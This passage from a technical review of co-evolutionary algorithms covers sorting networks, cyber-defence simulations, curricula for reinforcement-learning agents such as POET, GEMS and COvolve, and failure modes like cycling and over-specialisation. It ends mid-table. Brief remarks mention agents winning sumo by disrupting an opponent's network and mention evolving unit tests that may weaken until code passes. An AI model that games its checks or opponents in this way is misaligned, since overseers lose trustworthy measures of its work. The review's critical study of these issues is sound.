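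The argument is more convincing than the evidence. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were "consistently better and faster", but he gives only the best network from each condition, not the number of runs or how much they varied. Runs without parasites lasted up to 5,000 generations and tended to get stuck after a few hundred, while runs with parasites continued for tens of thousands. He also tried tests that changed over time or across the grid without evolving, but he published no results for them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the parasites adapting rather than from the tests simply changing. O'Reilly and colleagues cite a later experiment with this control, in which scrambled Rubik's Cubes evolved alongside programs that solve them. Co-evolution gave a benefit that replacing the cubes at random did not.

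Unlike most designers, Hillis could also check a finished sorting network conclusively by running all 65,536 tests, instead of relying on the score it earned against its parasites.

### Evolving one side or both in network defence

A program that defends a computer network has no such final test. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares evolving one side with evolving both in CybORG, a simulator for cyber security research. In the paper's scenario, a blue team of five agents defends several connected networks and a red team tries to disrupt them. Simulated users work on these networks. Whenever a user cannot do a task, blue loses points and red gains them, so blue's best possible score is zero.

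Hemberg and colleagues compared evolving one side with evolving both. A side evolving alone played a fixed opponent that chose its actions from a handwritten table of probabilities. When both sides evolved, each had ten candidates, every red candidate played every blue one, and a candidate's fitness was its average result. This took 100 pairings per generation, compared with 10 for one-sided evolution. The researchers ran at least 20 generations in six trials and repeated the comparison with four kinds of evolution. Two adjusted tables of action probabilities, and two evolved short programs, one of them using a language model to suggest mutations.

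In all four versions, both teams reached higher scores and held them for longer when they evolved alone. The fixed red team seems to have been too easy an opponent, since even the randomly generated first population of blue teams always included one with a perfect score of zero. When both teams evolved, blue rarely reached zero in one of the versions with tables, and both teams' scores fluctuated. In one of the versions with programs, the scores showed signs of oscillating.

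Blue scored lower against evolving attackers than against the fixed attacker, and red scored lower against evolving defenders than against the fixed defender. Both scores could be lower, even though red gains from the same events that lose blue points, because each was compared with a score against a different opponent. A team's best score could also fall between generations as its opponents changed, even though the program always copied the team's best candidate into the next generation.

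The lower scores therefore don't show whether co-evolution produced better or worse teams. Hemberg and colleagues did not test the finished teams against opponents from outside their own runs, which they list as a limitation. A direct comparison would test the blue teams evolved alone and those evolved against adapting attackers on the same new attackers. A defender with a perfect score against one weak attacker might do badly in that test. Populations of ten and a few dozen generations are also very small for a search of this kind, and the co-evolving runs needed ten times as many pairings per generation.

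### When the environment is the product

In most of the work so far, the designer builds environments to test or train an agent. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward* (2023), Goel, Neumann and colleagues instead trained an agent so that they could find a better environment. Their environment is a company network that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access rights. An attacker starts from an ordinary account and moves between accounts and computers, trying to reach the administrator account that controls everything.

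The defender can block five connections, for instance by revoking access rights. Each remaining connection has one probability that the attacker fails to cross it and another that the attempt is detected. After a failure the attacker can try another route, but detection ends the attack. The defender commits to a plan, then the attacker sees it and responds.

The lowest-return objective is the right one here because the defender wants a network that no attacker can get through, even though the same objective produces impassable corridors elsewhere. The edit budget keeps the problem realistic, since a defender with unlimited edits could cut off the administrator account, and nobody could then run the company's network.

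The attacker learns by training two neural networks together. The actor chooses the next move, and the critic predicts from the current state how likely the attacker is to succeed. The defender uses the critic as its fitness function. The critic's input represents a blocked connection in the same way as one the attacker has already tried and failed to cross, so the defender can encode any plan as a starting state and get the attacker's predicted chance of success without running a simulation. The critic is therefore a surrogate like those that predict failures for testers, except that it keeps learning as the attacker changes.

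The attacker trains against 20 plans in parallel. After every 20 rounds of training, the defender scores the plans again with the updated critic, discards those that now favour the attacker, and evolves replacements. A new plan enters the population only if its predicted success rate is within ten percentage points of the best. The program then normally removes the plan that adds least to the variety of blocked connections. The team wants variety because an attacker that trains against one plan at a time forgets the earlier ones, and because a plan that looks slightly worse now may turn out better once the attacker has improved.

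They tried this on artificial networks of three sizes and compared it with an ordinary evolutionary search and with a greedy method, which repeatedly blocks whichever connection helps most. Each figure is the average of five runs under each of three assumptions about how failure and detection rates are related.

| Attacker's success rate | 1,000 computers | 2,000 computers | 4,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
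| Evolution with variety | 41.0% | 29.3% | 20.4% |
| Ordinary evolution | 44.3% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Greedy blocking | 50.7% | 35.9% | 23.9% |

Evolution with variety had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of network size and assumption. Its rate was fairly close to that of ordinary evolution, lower by three to four percentage points on average. A run took about 45 hours on the smallest network and about 129 on the largest.

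These rates come from simulating 5,000 attacks on each final plan, so errors in the critic's predictions do not affect them directly. But they only measure how well this particular attacker did, and a better attacker could succeed more often, so they are lower limits on the risk. Goel and colleagues note that calculating the best possible attack is #P-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently on large networks. During the search, too, a plan can look strong only because the attacker has not yet learned how to get round it.

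The obvious check is to train a new attacker on the finished plan. Goel and colleagues describe doing this in a separate experiment, where their plans again beat those from an older method, by 1.8 points on the smaller network and 1.1 on the larger. But the success rates reported for their own plans differ by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point between the two experiments. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so both tables probably show the same measurement.

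### How an arms race can end

All of these systems rely on the biological idea of an arms race. As predators get better at catching prey, selection favours prey that are better at escaping, which in turn favours better predators. Dawkins and Krebs (1979) describe this escalation in *Arms races between and within species* and list four ways it can end.

One side can become so much stronger than the other that every agent fails in every environment, or every agent passes every one. All candidates on a side then have the same fitness, so selection becomes random. Researchers call this disengagement. For example, if the designer fills every corridor with obstacles, its score is perfect, but the agents stop learning. The losing side rarely goes extinct, because the population size is usually fixed.

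One side may instead reach its optimum, which stops the other from reaching its own. For example, no parasite can score against a sorting network that sorts all inputs. Similarly, if an agent could solve every solvable maze, a designer rewarded for regret would score only zero. Its scores would also be zero if its search had got stuck, so a tester needs an independent way to tell which has happened. Hillis could test a network on all 65,536 sequences, but for most agents the best available check is a new search with a different method or starting point.

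The designer and the agent may also settle at a local optimum together, as flowers and bees do in an example of co-evolution from Dawkins and Krebs. No small change then helps either of them, although a large one might. For example, if a designer can alter only one cell of a corridor at a time, every change may make the corridor easier, even though a different arrangement of three cells would defeat the agent. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because it rules out only small improvements. Trying larger mutations or a batch of new random environments can show whether the pair has reached a Nash equilibrium or only a local optimum.

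The last possibility is that the race never ends, as at the fork where the pit and the agent keep switching sides. Biologists have a related idea, the Red Queen hypothesis. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises it as continual evolution in which species have to keep changing to survive their enemies, while their average fitness stays the same. When a designer and an agent are in such a cycle, the log shows environments and behaviour changing in every generation, but the agent may be relearning something it knew a hundred generations earlier.

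Dawkins and Krebs also argue that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They call this the "life-dinner principle", because a rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while the fox only loses a meal. In a program, the user sets the strength of selection on each side through the number of generations per turn, the share of candidates that breed and the mutation rate. If runs always end with the designer far ahead, these settings may therefore explain the result more than the difficulty of the task does.

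They do not claim that most evolutionary change comes from arms races, and the loop does not guarantee an arms race. According to Nolfi and Pagliuca, early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in cycles. The robots made real progress at first, but later they improved against their current opponents while getting worse against strategies that those opponents would eventually adopt again.

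## Training agents on environments that evolve with them

Hillis evolved tests to get better sorting networks. Since 2019, several groups have applied the same idea to agents that learn from rewards. A search finds environments that are hard for the current agent, the agent trains on them, and the search starts again with the improved agent. To check whether this helps, researchers usually train a second agent on random environments with the same learning method and test both agents in environments that neither has seen.

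### A factory robot and four obstacles

In *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot in a factory of 7 × 8 cells. The robot must carry five items between five fixed workstations, and each item has its own sequence of one to three stops. The robot gains 100 points for each valid pick-up or delivery, and loses 1 for each move, 50 for an invalid pick-up or delivery and 100 for a collision. The designer places only four obstacles, so a genome is a list of four cells. The program throws out layouts that make the task impossible, such as those that wall in a workstation.

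The robot uses Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future return of each action. The designer keeps 500 layouts and selects for those where the robot's return is lowest. Crossover takes each obstacle from one parent or the other, mutation moves one obstacle by one cell, and the designer adds a few random layouts to keep the population varied. The robot trains once on each of the 500 layouts. The designer then evolves them for 500 generations against the improved robot, and the robot trains on the new set.

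On 1,000 random test layouts, this robot scored higher and finished the job more often than a robot trained on the same number of random layouts. That comparison leaves out the time taken by the search, which ran for about 10,000 generations during 10,000 training episodes and tested the robot in every new layout. Gabor and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods after equal running time, about 14 hours on a standard computer. The evolutionary method was still slightly ahead, but the plot shows only one run of each method.

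With 5 or 10 generations between training rounds, the robot did about as well as one trained on random layouts, but with 25 or 50 it did better. After only a few generations the layouts have hardly changed, so the robot keeps training on nearly the same ones.

Gabor and colleagues call their result the "exam effect". An agent that can handle hard layouts can also handle easy ones, so it doesn't need to practise on the easy ones. This is plausible in the factory, where every layout calls for much the same skill. The same reasoning did not hold in Beukman and colleagues' lever game, where the designer kept hiding the answer and the agent then did badly even when the answer was visible.

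The factory's search space is also very small, with only about 367,000 ways to place four obstacles on 56 cells, so a tester could run a finished robot in every layout.

### One agent per environment, or one for all

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang and colleagues also published in 2019, trains a separate agent for every environment. It evolves obstacle courses for a two-legged walking robot, starting with one course and one untrained agent. The program periodically mutates a course and keeps the result if it is neither too easy nor too hard, which in the original walking task meant a reward between 50 and 300. The new course gets a copy of whichever existing agent does best on it, which then trains there. The program also tries agents on one another's courses. Gabor and colleagues explain these transfers as a way out of local optima, because an agent that learned a better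 technique elsewhere can replace one that has stopped improving on its own course.

POET therefore produces a collection of courses with a specialist agent for each. Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, tested such a specialist on unfamiliar courses from a standard random generator. The best POET agent failed on 85 per cent of them, against 10 per cent for an ordinary agent trained on random courses. On its own training courses, the POET agent did about as well as the original POET paper had reported. Song blames the narrow range of courses and the division of training among many agents, which leaves less for each. The test is rather hard on POET, since it uses a single specialist from the collection as a generalist.

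ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, trains a single agent and keeps a store of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. After the agent trains on a stored level, the program makes a few random edits to that level and runs the agent in the edited version. If the estimated regret is high there too, the new level joins the store. A small edit to a level that the agent can almost solve often produces another such level, whereas a generator that builds each level from scratch has to find them by chance.

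### The genetic curriculum

Song's genetic curriculum also trains one agent but relies more on crossover than on mutation. The benchmark simulators normally use random numbers to choose settings such as the size of the next obstacle or when a motor loses power. Song's genome is this sequence of numbers, and it can be any length. In the obstacle courses, it grew to 10 to 15 times its original length during training.

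Before each round of training, the program creates 100 random scenarios and runs the agent in each. It keeps those where the agent fails and breeds new ones from them. Short genomes are more likely to become parents because they contain less material unrelated to the failure. Once the program has collected 100 failures, or 300 for the obstacle courses, the agent trains on them with a standard reinforcement learning method.

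The table compares this with the same learning method on random scenarios. The tests used 1,000 or 2,500 random scenarios per task.

| Task | Failure rate, random training | Failure rate, genetic curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, obstacle courses | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Walking robot, weakened motors | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Moon lander, weakened engines | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Two-legged robot with a load | 4.3% | 2.4% |
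| One-legged robot with a load | 13.0% | 7.3% |

Song describes the agents as two to eight times less likely to fail. The factor of eight comes from the lander, and the other four factors range from 1.7 to 2.6. Given the standard errors, the improvement is convincing for the lander and the obstacle courses but could be chance for the two robots with loads. The random agent also had an advantage in these tests, because its training scenarios came from the same generator as the test scenarios.

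Average reward alone would have shown little of the difference between the two agents. On the obstacle courses they earned 292 and 304, but one failed more than twice as often.

Each training run on the obstacle courses took one to two weeks, so Song did only three runs per method on them, compared with ten on the last three tasks in the table.

### Evolving the opponent too

Song and Schneider (2025), in *Genetic Algorithm for Curriculum Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to competitive games, where the opponent is part of what makes a situation hard. Their method, GEMS, evolves a genome with three parts:

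- the number of a saved earlier version of the agent, which will be the opponent
- a list of timed actions for a scripted opponent, which plays if that number is zero
- the settings of the game, such as the starting positions of two aircraft.

The scripted opponent is there to stop the agent from learning tricks. In a sumo game between four-legged robots, for instance, an agent can win without learning to push, by waving its legs in a way that disrupts the other robot's neural network. This doesn't work against a script, because a script doesn't react to anything. The script stays in the genome even when a saved agent plays in its place, so the search does not lose it.

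The chance that a scenario becomes a parent is proportional to

regret × (1 − G),

where G is 1 if the agent won, 0 for a draw and −1 if it lost. With equal regret, a lost game counts twice as much as a drawn one, and a won game is never a parent. The program takes these results from the training games themselves, which saves the separate test runs that the original genetic curriculum needed.

Song's thesis reports a tournament between GEMS and five other methods. Fictitious self-play, the simplest, trains an agent against earlier versions of itself with random game settings. PSRO (policy-space response oracles) instead chooses the mix of earlier versions by calculating an approximate equilibrium. The table shows the share of games won and lost; the rest were draws.

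| Game | Fictitious self-play | PSRO | GEMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 59% won, 39% lost | 56% won, 42% lost | 72% won, 25% lost |
| Volleyball | 40% won, 55% lost | 40% won, 55% lost | 48% won, 28% lost |
| Air combat | 37% won, 14% lost | 35% won, 14% lost | 41% won, 8% lost |
| Robot sumo | 38% won, 34% lost | 37% won, 42% lost | 44% won, 21% lost |
| Hiding a target from an adversary | 50% won, 50% lost | 53% won, 47% lost | 53% won, 47% lost |

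GEMS was clearly ahead in Pong and sumo, but only equalled PSRO in the last game. In volleyball, a method that adjusts the settings without a genetic algorithm won 47 per cent and lost 28 per cent, practically the same as GEMS. All methods trained for the same number of steps, 7 million in most games, and a run took 5 to 15 days. PSRO also needs extra games to calculate its equilibrium, and Song did not count these.

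### COvolve

In all of these systems, someone first decides which settings the designer may change. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, March 2026) loosened this restriction by having a language model write both the environments and the agents as Python programs. Each environment program generates a new layout for every run, and each agent program turns an observation into an action without a neural network. An earlier system, Eurekaverse, also used a language model to write environments, but it kept only the latest agent.

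COvolve starts with a simple environment and repeats four steps.

1. The language model receives the code and score of the best agent so far and writes several changed versions. The program runs each in the newest environment and keeps the one that succeeds most often.
2. The program runs all agents so far in all environments so far, 100 times per pair, and records the success rates in a table.
3. From this table it calculates a mixture of agents, which gives each agent a probability of being used in a run.
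4. The language model receives the code of these agents and their probabilities, and writes several changed versions of the newest environment. The program keeps the one where the mixture succeeds least often.

If m(i, j) is the success rate of agent i in environment j, and p(i) is the probability of using agent i, step 3 solves

maximise over p the smallest value, over all environments j, of Σ p(i) · m(i, j).

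This is a linear program, so standard software finds the answer quickly. Suppose there are two agents and two environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| New agent | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The old agent's lowest success rate is 0.3 and the new agent's is 0.4. If the program uses the old agent in 40 per cent of runs and the new one in the other 60 per cent, the success rate is 0.6 in both environments, and no other split gives a higher worst case.

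Suppose the language model proposes two new environments. In the first, the old agent succeeds in 50 per cent of its runs and the new agent in 30 per cent, so the mixture's success rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. In the second, the old agent succeeds in 90 per cent and the new agent in 10 per cent, so the mixture's rate is 0.42. The program keeps the first, although the second is harder for the new agent. A designer that tested only the latest agent would have picked the second, which the old agent can already solve.

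Because COvolve rewards the designer for the lowest success rate, it must guard against impossible environments. In the mazes and the navigation task, functions that the language model may not change check that a route to the goal exists. The driving prompt forbids buses and trucks that might block the road.

Sygkounas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to evolve three kinds of environment: mazes with locked doors, courses where a disc must get past rectangular obstacles, and traffic scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. A drive succeeds only if the car finishes its route in time without colliding or running a red light. In one evolved scene, the language model placed a car beside the road to confuse the agent. The best driving agent can tell a parked car from one waiting in traffic, and overtakes the parked car when no one is coming.

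As the environments accumulated, the latest agent got worse at some of the earlier ones, while the mixture kept its success rate across the whole set. The mixture's benefit depended on how much the latest agent had forgotten. In the mazes of the main run, the latest agent was also the best single agent on average, so the mixture had less room to improve on it. The main results come from one run per task, with a second in an appendix. Sygkounas and colleagues did not average the two runs because each produces its own environments, and they do not report how much computation the method used.

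Their main ablation tests whether the intermediate environments are necessary. They gave the language model the hardest environment in each task from the start and let it improve an initial agent over the same kind of mutation steps. This consistently failed. In another ablation, which used the weaker model GPT-4.1, the environments were simpler and the agents worse, but the mixture still did better than the latest agent alone. That comparison is also based on a single run.

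Conventional learning agents did badly on the evolved environments. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, succeeded in 12 per cent of runs in the first maze and in none in two later ones. In the navigation task, its success rate fell from 62 per cent to 6 and then to zero. The comparison is weak evidence about co-evolution, because PPO started with far less knowledge than COvolve's agents. COvolve's best maze agent plans its route with A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm that GPT-5.2 had learned before the experiment. PPO had to learn everything from a reward given only at the goal.

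None of these ablations tests whether the environments have to respond to the agent. Some of the rise in difficulty came from the instructions. The navigation prompt includes instructions to add obstacles, narrow the passages and increase the distance to the goal, and the maze prompt fixes the grid size and number of doors in advance. A designer following such instructions without information about the agents would also produce increasingly hard environments. The obvious control would keep the prompts but leave out the agents' code and scores, and choose among the proposed environments at random.

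### Tasks that adapt to a language model

COvolve leaves the language model unchanged. In other recent systems, the language model is the agent, and its tasks change as it improves. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways environments evolve. An environment can adjust the difficulty of its tasks to the agent, add new kinds of scenario, or change internal parameters so that the agent meets a wider range of situations.

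Zong and colleagues describe dozens of systems, many of which adjust difficulty. For agents that use software tools, some task generators turn the agent's failed attempts into new tasks. Socratic-SWE builds repair tasks from records of a programming agent's earlier work and trains the agent on them. SEAD trains a customer-service agent with simulated customers and selects more difficult ones as the agent improves. For agents that operate a computer, some systems alter details such as times and quantities in existing tasks.

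As with any co-evolving pair, the success rate during training does not show whether the agent is improving, so the trainer needs a fixed benchmark.

The problem is worse when the scoring changes too. RLAnything rewrites the tasks and the reward while it trains the agent, and CURE evolves the unit tests, the small programs that check whether the agent's code works. A rising pass rate could then come from better code or weaker tests. Most programming tasks have no complete test like the one Hillis had for his sorting networks, but human-written tests kept out of training can at least reveal serious drift.

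Li and colleagues report that methods for checking the correctness of generated environments are well established, while diversity, complexity and realism have been studied much less. A trainer can therefore often confirm that 10,000 generated tasks have correct answers, but has a harder time telling whether they are 10,000 different tasks or a few dozen with the names and numbers changed.

### Difficulty, variety and computation

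Agents trained on evolved environments usually face harder environments than agents trained on random ones. The range of environments may also differ, and the search uses extra simulation. Any of these differences could explain a better result, even if evolution itself added nothing.

Song's ablation on the obstacle courses separates some of them. One variant generated random courses and trained the agent only on those the agent failed. This kept the genetic curriculum's difficulty filter but removed the breeding.

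| Training courses | Failure rate in the test |
|---|---|
| Random | 10.2% |
| Random, only those the agent failed | 24.5% |
| One failed course at a time, repeated | 33.3% |
| Genetic curriculum without crossover | 17.6% |
| Genetic curriculum without mutation | 8.5% |
| Full genetic curriculum | 4.0% |

Training with the difficulty filter alone more than doubled the failure rate. Song's explanation is that bred courses resemble one another, so a skill the agent learns on one is useful on the next. Turning one training course into the next required changing about 11 numbers on average in the full genetic curriculum and 23 among randomly found failures. But similarity is not enough, since repeating a single course gave the worst result. Without mutation, the courses were as similar as in the full method but covered less of the space of possible courses, and the failure rate was about twice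 as high.

This is the best evidence here that breeding environments can improve on a difficulty filter, but it applies only to a filter that keeps environments where the agent fails. Sampling for Learnability instead favours random levels that the agent solves about half the time, and it doesn't breed or edit any levels. In Mead and colleagues' key-and-door mazes, it did better than training on unfiltered random levels. Song did not compare the genetic curriculum with this kind of filter, which might have closed part of the gap.

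Mead and colleagues ran each regret estimate on the same mazes, both with plain replay of random mazes and with ACCEL, so their results also show what editing adds. Editing raised the solve rate by more than 0.4 with the two older estimates, PVL and MaxMC, but by only 0.06 with their own estimate, MNA. Replay with MNA and no editing already did better than ACCEL with either of the older estimates. In this task, at least, switching to a better regret estimate would help more than adding evolution to a poor one.

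The ablation of GEMS in air combat is harder to interpret. The full method had an average return of 139. Leaving out regret lowered this only to 128, which is within the uncertainty, and leaving out crossover lowered it to 76. Three other changes were disastrous:

- replacing the genetic algorithm with random search and a store of past scenarios (−235)
- removing the scripted opponent (−214)
- selecting scenarios by regret alone, whether the agent had won or lost (−218).

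These three versions did about as badly as MAESTRO, an earlier method that selects opponents and settings by regret, which had a return of −227. But MAESTRO won only 10 per cent of its games in the air combat tournament, while fictitious self-play won 37 per cent with random settings and no curriculum. The ablation therefore shows that the parts of GEMS depend on one another, but not that an agent needs evolved scenarios to fly well. Compared with fictitious self-play, which is a better baseline for the whole method, GEMS won four percentage points more of its games and lost six points fewer.

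Random search probably did so badly here partly because an aircraft eventually crashes without control input, and few random scripts will keep one in the air. The agent therefore gets no useful opponent at the start. Song's genetic algorithm found scripts that made the opponent circle nearby, which let an untrained agent practise following it.

Extra computation is the easiest of these explanations to check, but few of the studies check it. Song repeated the lander experiment and counted every simulator step, including those used by the search. The agent trained with the genetic curriculum improved more slowly at first, but then reached a lower failure rate than the agent trained on random scenarios. Gabor and colleagues compared methods at equal running time and also found an advantage for the evolutionary method, though a smaller one.

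### Environments and opponents from outside the search

Most of these test environments came from a random generator, which may rarely produce the situations that people build. On mazes designed by people, the PAIRED agents of Dennis and colleagues outperformed agents trained on random mazes. However, PAIRED's designer was a trained neural network, not a genetic algorithm.

Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve's agents in three standard mazes and in a CARLA town that the designer had not used. The table gives the average success rates over two runs, with 100 test episodes in each. The last column is for a mixture of all agents so far, each with equal probability.

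| Test | Latest agent only | COvolve's mixture | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Door and key | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Locked room | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Unfamiliar town | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

The standard mazes in the results table were too easy to show a difference between COvolve and the version that keeps only the latest agent. They contain at most one locked door and one key, while the evolved mazes require the agent to use several doors and keys in the right order. One would also expect a perfect score from any agent that plans with A\*, however it came to do so. The paper includes a picture of a much harder standard maze, ObstructedMaze-Full, but its results table has no score for it.

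The unfamiliar town is a harder test, with sharper turns, narrower lanes and more junctions than the training town. COvolve's mixture succeeded more often there than the latest agent alone, but a difference of 0.09 between averages of two runs could easily be chance. The table does not show whether evolution helped, because both versions trained on evolved traffic and there is no comparison with an agent developed over the same number of steps in random traffic.

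Song tested the GEMS agent in the sumo game against a robot that OpenAI had trained with a handmade curriculum and self-play. The agent had never faced this robot in training, but it won 50.9 per cent of their matches and lost 37.2 per cent, so its skill was not limited to beating opponents from its own training. Song reports no matches between OpenAI's robot and agents trained with the other methods. Such matches would have shown how much of this success came from the evolved scenarios.

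## How co-evolution fails and how to detect it

Many co-evolutionary runs have no outside opponent like the OpenAI robot in Song's sumo test, and the scores inside a run can look good while neither side is improving. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes four ways this happens. The two sides can cycle through the same strategies. They can disengage because one side wins every contest. One side can over-specialise, becoming very good against its current opponents but bad against others. Or both can settle at a poor level, which Cartlidge calls a mediocre stable state. Forgetting, the loss of an ability that no current opponent tests, contributes to several of these failures.

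### The two-door game

The fork from the introduction can be played as a game with two doors instead of two paths. The designer traps one door, and the agent walks through one. The agent scores 1 if it gets through safely; otherwise, the designer scores 1. The sides take turns, and each plays its best response.

| Move | Who moves | Trap | Agent's door | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | left | left | caught |
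| 1 | agent | left | right | safe |
| 2 | designer | right | right | caught |
| 3 | agent | right | left | safe |
| 4 | designer | left | left | caught |

Every move raised the mover's score from 0 to 1, yet after four moves the pair was back where it started. The last agent is identical to the first, so it cannot do better against any trap.

A log of the scores would not reveal this, because the curve would be flat. The agent is caught every time if the log records the result after each of the designer's moves, and safe every time if it records the result after each of the agent's moves.

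Loops like this can also arise from rules that do not look circular. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied co-evolution between players represented only by numbers. Suppose a game of this kind in which each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number in the position where the two differ least. Then (2, 9) beats (7, 8), because they differ by 5 in the first position and by only 1 in the second, where (2, 9) has the higher number. Similarly, (7, 8) beats (4, 6), and (4, 6) beats (2, 9). A search that always moves to whatever beats the current opponent can cycle through these three players forever.

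### Why fitness curves mislead

Each generation of a co-evolving population faces different opponents, so Cartlidge argues that fitness values from different generations do not measure the same quantity.

Suppose that an agent has skill s, an environment has difficulty d, and the agent's success rate is s/(s + d).

| | Skill | Difficulty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 20 | 20 | 50% |
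| Later, if both sides improve | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Later, if both sides get worse | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The curve can therefore stay flat while both sides improve threefold, and it can rise while the agent gets worse if the environments become easier at a faster rate.

*Co-evolutionary dynamics on a deformable landscape*, by Ebner, Watson and Alexander, uses a simple simulation to show how fitness can stay level while species constantly change. Each species is a point on a line, and its fitness is the height of the ground beneath it. The species climbs uphill, but it also presses the ground down, as a heavy ball dents a rubber sheet. If the dent keeps up with the species, the species travels a long way without getting any higher, and its fitness curve looks the same as that of a species that never moved.

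### Cycling and forgetting in predator and prey robots

In *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano found a loop like the one in the two-door game, but in a much richer setting. They evolved simulated Khepera robots, the wheeled model that Sipper had guided with lamps. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast, but its sensors reached only 3 to 4 centimetres and left blind spots at the rear left and rear right. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 time steps, and the prey scored 1 if it escaped.

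The predators switched between chasing the prey and lying in wait for it, while the prey switched between staying still and driving fast.

| | Prey stays still | Prey drives fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | predator usually wins | prey usually wins |
| Predator waits | prey usually wins | predator usually wins |

In the best of ten runs, the prey started driving fast in generation 21, gave this up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 58 and again in generation 98. The predators started lying in wait in generation 10, switched to chasing after 28 generations, and returned to waiting in generation 57. The table simplifies the behaviour, since each strategy was a family of similar ones and none won every time.

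The robots cycled even though each was tested against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, probably because ten generations was too few. Fast prey had been out of favour for about 22 generations when they returned, so for more than half of that time the predators had faced none in their tests.

The prey also lost a strategy that might have ended the cycle. Some circled slowly until they sensed a predator and then drove off at speed, which could work against both a chaser and an ambusher. But they sometimes sensed the predator too late, and Nolfi and Floreano suggest that against either kind of predator, prey specialised for that kind may have done slightly better. Selection depended only on how the robots performed against recent opponents, so specialised prey replaced the versatile ones.

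To test whether poor senses were part of the cause, they gave the prey a camera with a 220-degree view. Later predators and prey then did better, on average over ten runs, against opponents from the whole run. This fits their explanation that the original prey changed strategy because it could not improve the one it had. The predators in the best run still got worse over the last 20 generations, so the camera did not remove the problem entirely.

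An agent can forget an ability without causing a cycle. If it never needs the ability again during the run, nothing in the log shows the loss. COvolve's latest agents, for example, had become worse in some earlier environments, and Sygkounas and colleagues could see this only because they kept running every agent in every environment. The sign of forgetting is a newer agent that fails in an environment where an older one passed.

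### Disengagement

In another number game, the agent passes if its number is larger than the environment's. Each genome has 100 bits, and its number is the count of ones. If all the agents are near 60 and all the environments near 80, every agent fails. An agent with 62 ones is better than an agent with 58, but both score 0, so the better one is no more likely to reproduce.

Without selection, both populations then drift down towards 50 ones, because a random bit flip removes a one 60 per cent of the time in a genome with 60 ones and 80 per cent of the time in a genome with 80. Some agents may eventually pass again, which raises the success rate from zero even though both agents and environments are worse than when selection stopped.

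In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) observed one side briefly losing every game when they evolved two populations of 25 rock-paper-scissors players against each other. In generation 48 of one run, every player in the first population chose scissors and every player in the second chose rock. A mutation to paper would have won, but a mutation to rock also helped because it produced draws. The losing side switched to rock, which looks like a mistake unless one knows that all its players were losing. A single mutation can restart the contest in a game this simple, but an agent that fails in every maze may need many changes before it passes one, and none of the intermediate changes improves its score.

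A tester can check directly by seeing whether candidates on the same side still get different scores. In a noisy simulator, luck can make the scores differ even when all the candidates are equally bad, so the tester should rerun the apparent winners with new seeds and see whether they stay ahead.

Some experimenters try to keep the sides matched from the start. Nolfi and Pagliuca set the top wheel speed of their predators at 85 per cent of the prey's so that neither species would reach the highest or lowest possible fitness.

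### Over-specialisation

Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who evolve against opponents with slow reactions. Hitting harder wins points, so the players gain power but lose agility, accuracy and stamina. An all-round player from elsewhere could then beat them.

A game between pairs of numbers shows why this is hard to notice from inside the run. In this version, the two players are compared at the position where they differ most, and the higher number wins. Agents and environments both start near (50, 50), and selection happens to push up the first number. Many generations later, the agents are at (90, 30) and the environments at (85, 28). An agent passes these environments because the largest difference is in the first position, where it leads by 5. It also passes the original environments at (50, 50), where it leads by 40 in the first position. But it fails in an outside environment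 at (70, 60), where the largest difference is in the second position and it trails by 30. Testing agents against past opponents would show steady progress without revealing this weakness.

*Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, describes an experiment in which selection discarded a strong generalist for a specialist. Simulated creatures built from jointed blocks competed in pairs for a cube, and each creature's score depended on how much closer to the cube it finished than its opponent. Every creature faced only the current champion of the other population. After 500 generations, Miconi and Channon sampled every tenth champion and replayed the matches.

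Around generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat every sampled champion the other population ever produced. Ten generations later it was gone, because selection was based only on the margin against the current opponent, and a different creature had done better by that measure. The other population soon took the lead with creatures that beat the newcomer but would have lost to the discarded champion.

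A new type of opponent can also cause this kind of loss. Several times in the record, one population produced an unfamiliar type of champion, and the other population's new champion suddenly performed badly against many opponents. It had become champion because it lost least badly to the unfamiliar opponent, even though it wasn't good against many others.

### Mediocre stable states

A mediocre stable state is a poor local optimum that both sides share. Candidates' scores can still differ, so selection works, but it keeps choosing similar strategies. The best candidates of successive generations behave alike, and more computing time brings only small adjustments.

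Ebner and colleagues' simulation produces this sort of standstill. It has 20 species on the same line, and each dents the ground around it. In one set of experiments, each species kept some of its previous speed as it climbed, and only the delay before the dents formed varied.

| Delay before the ground gives way | What the species did |
|---|---|
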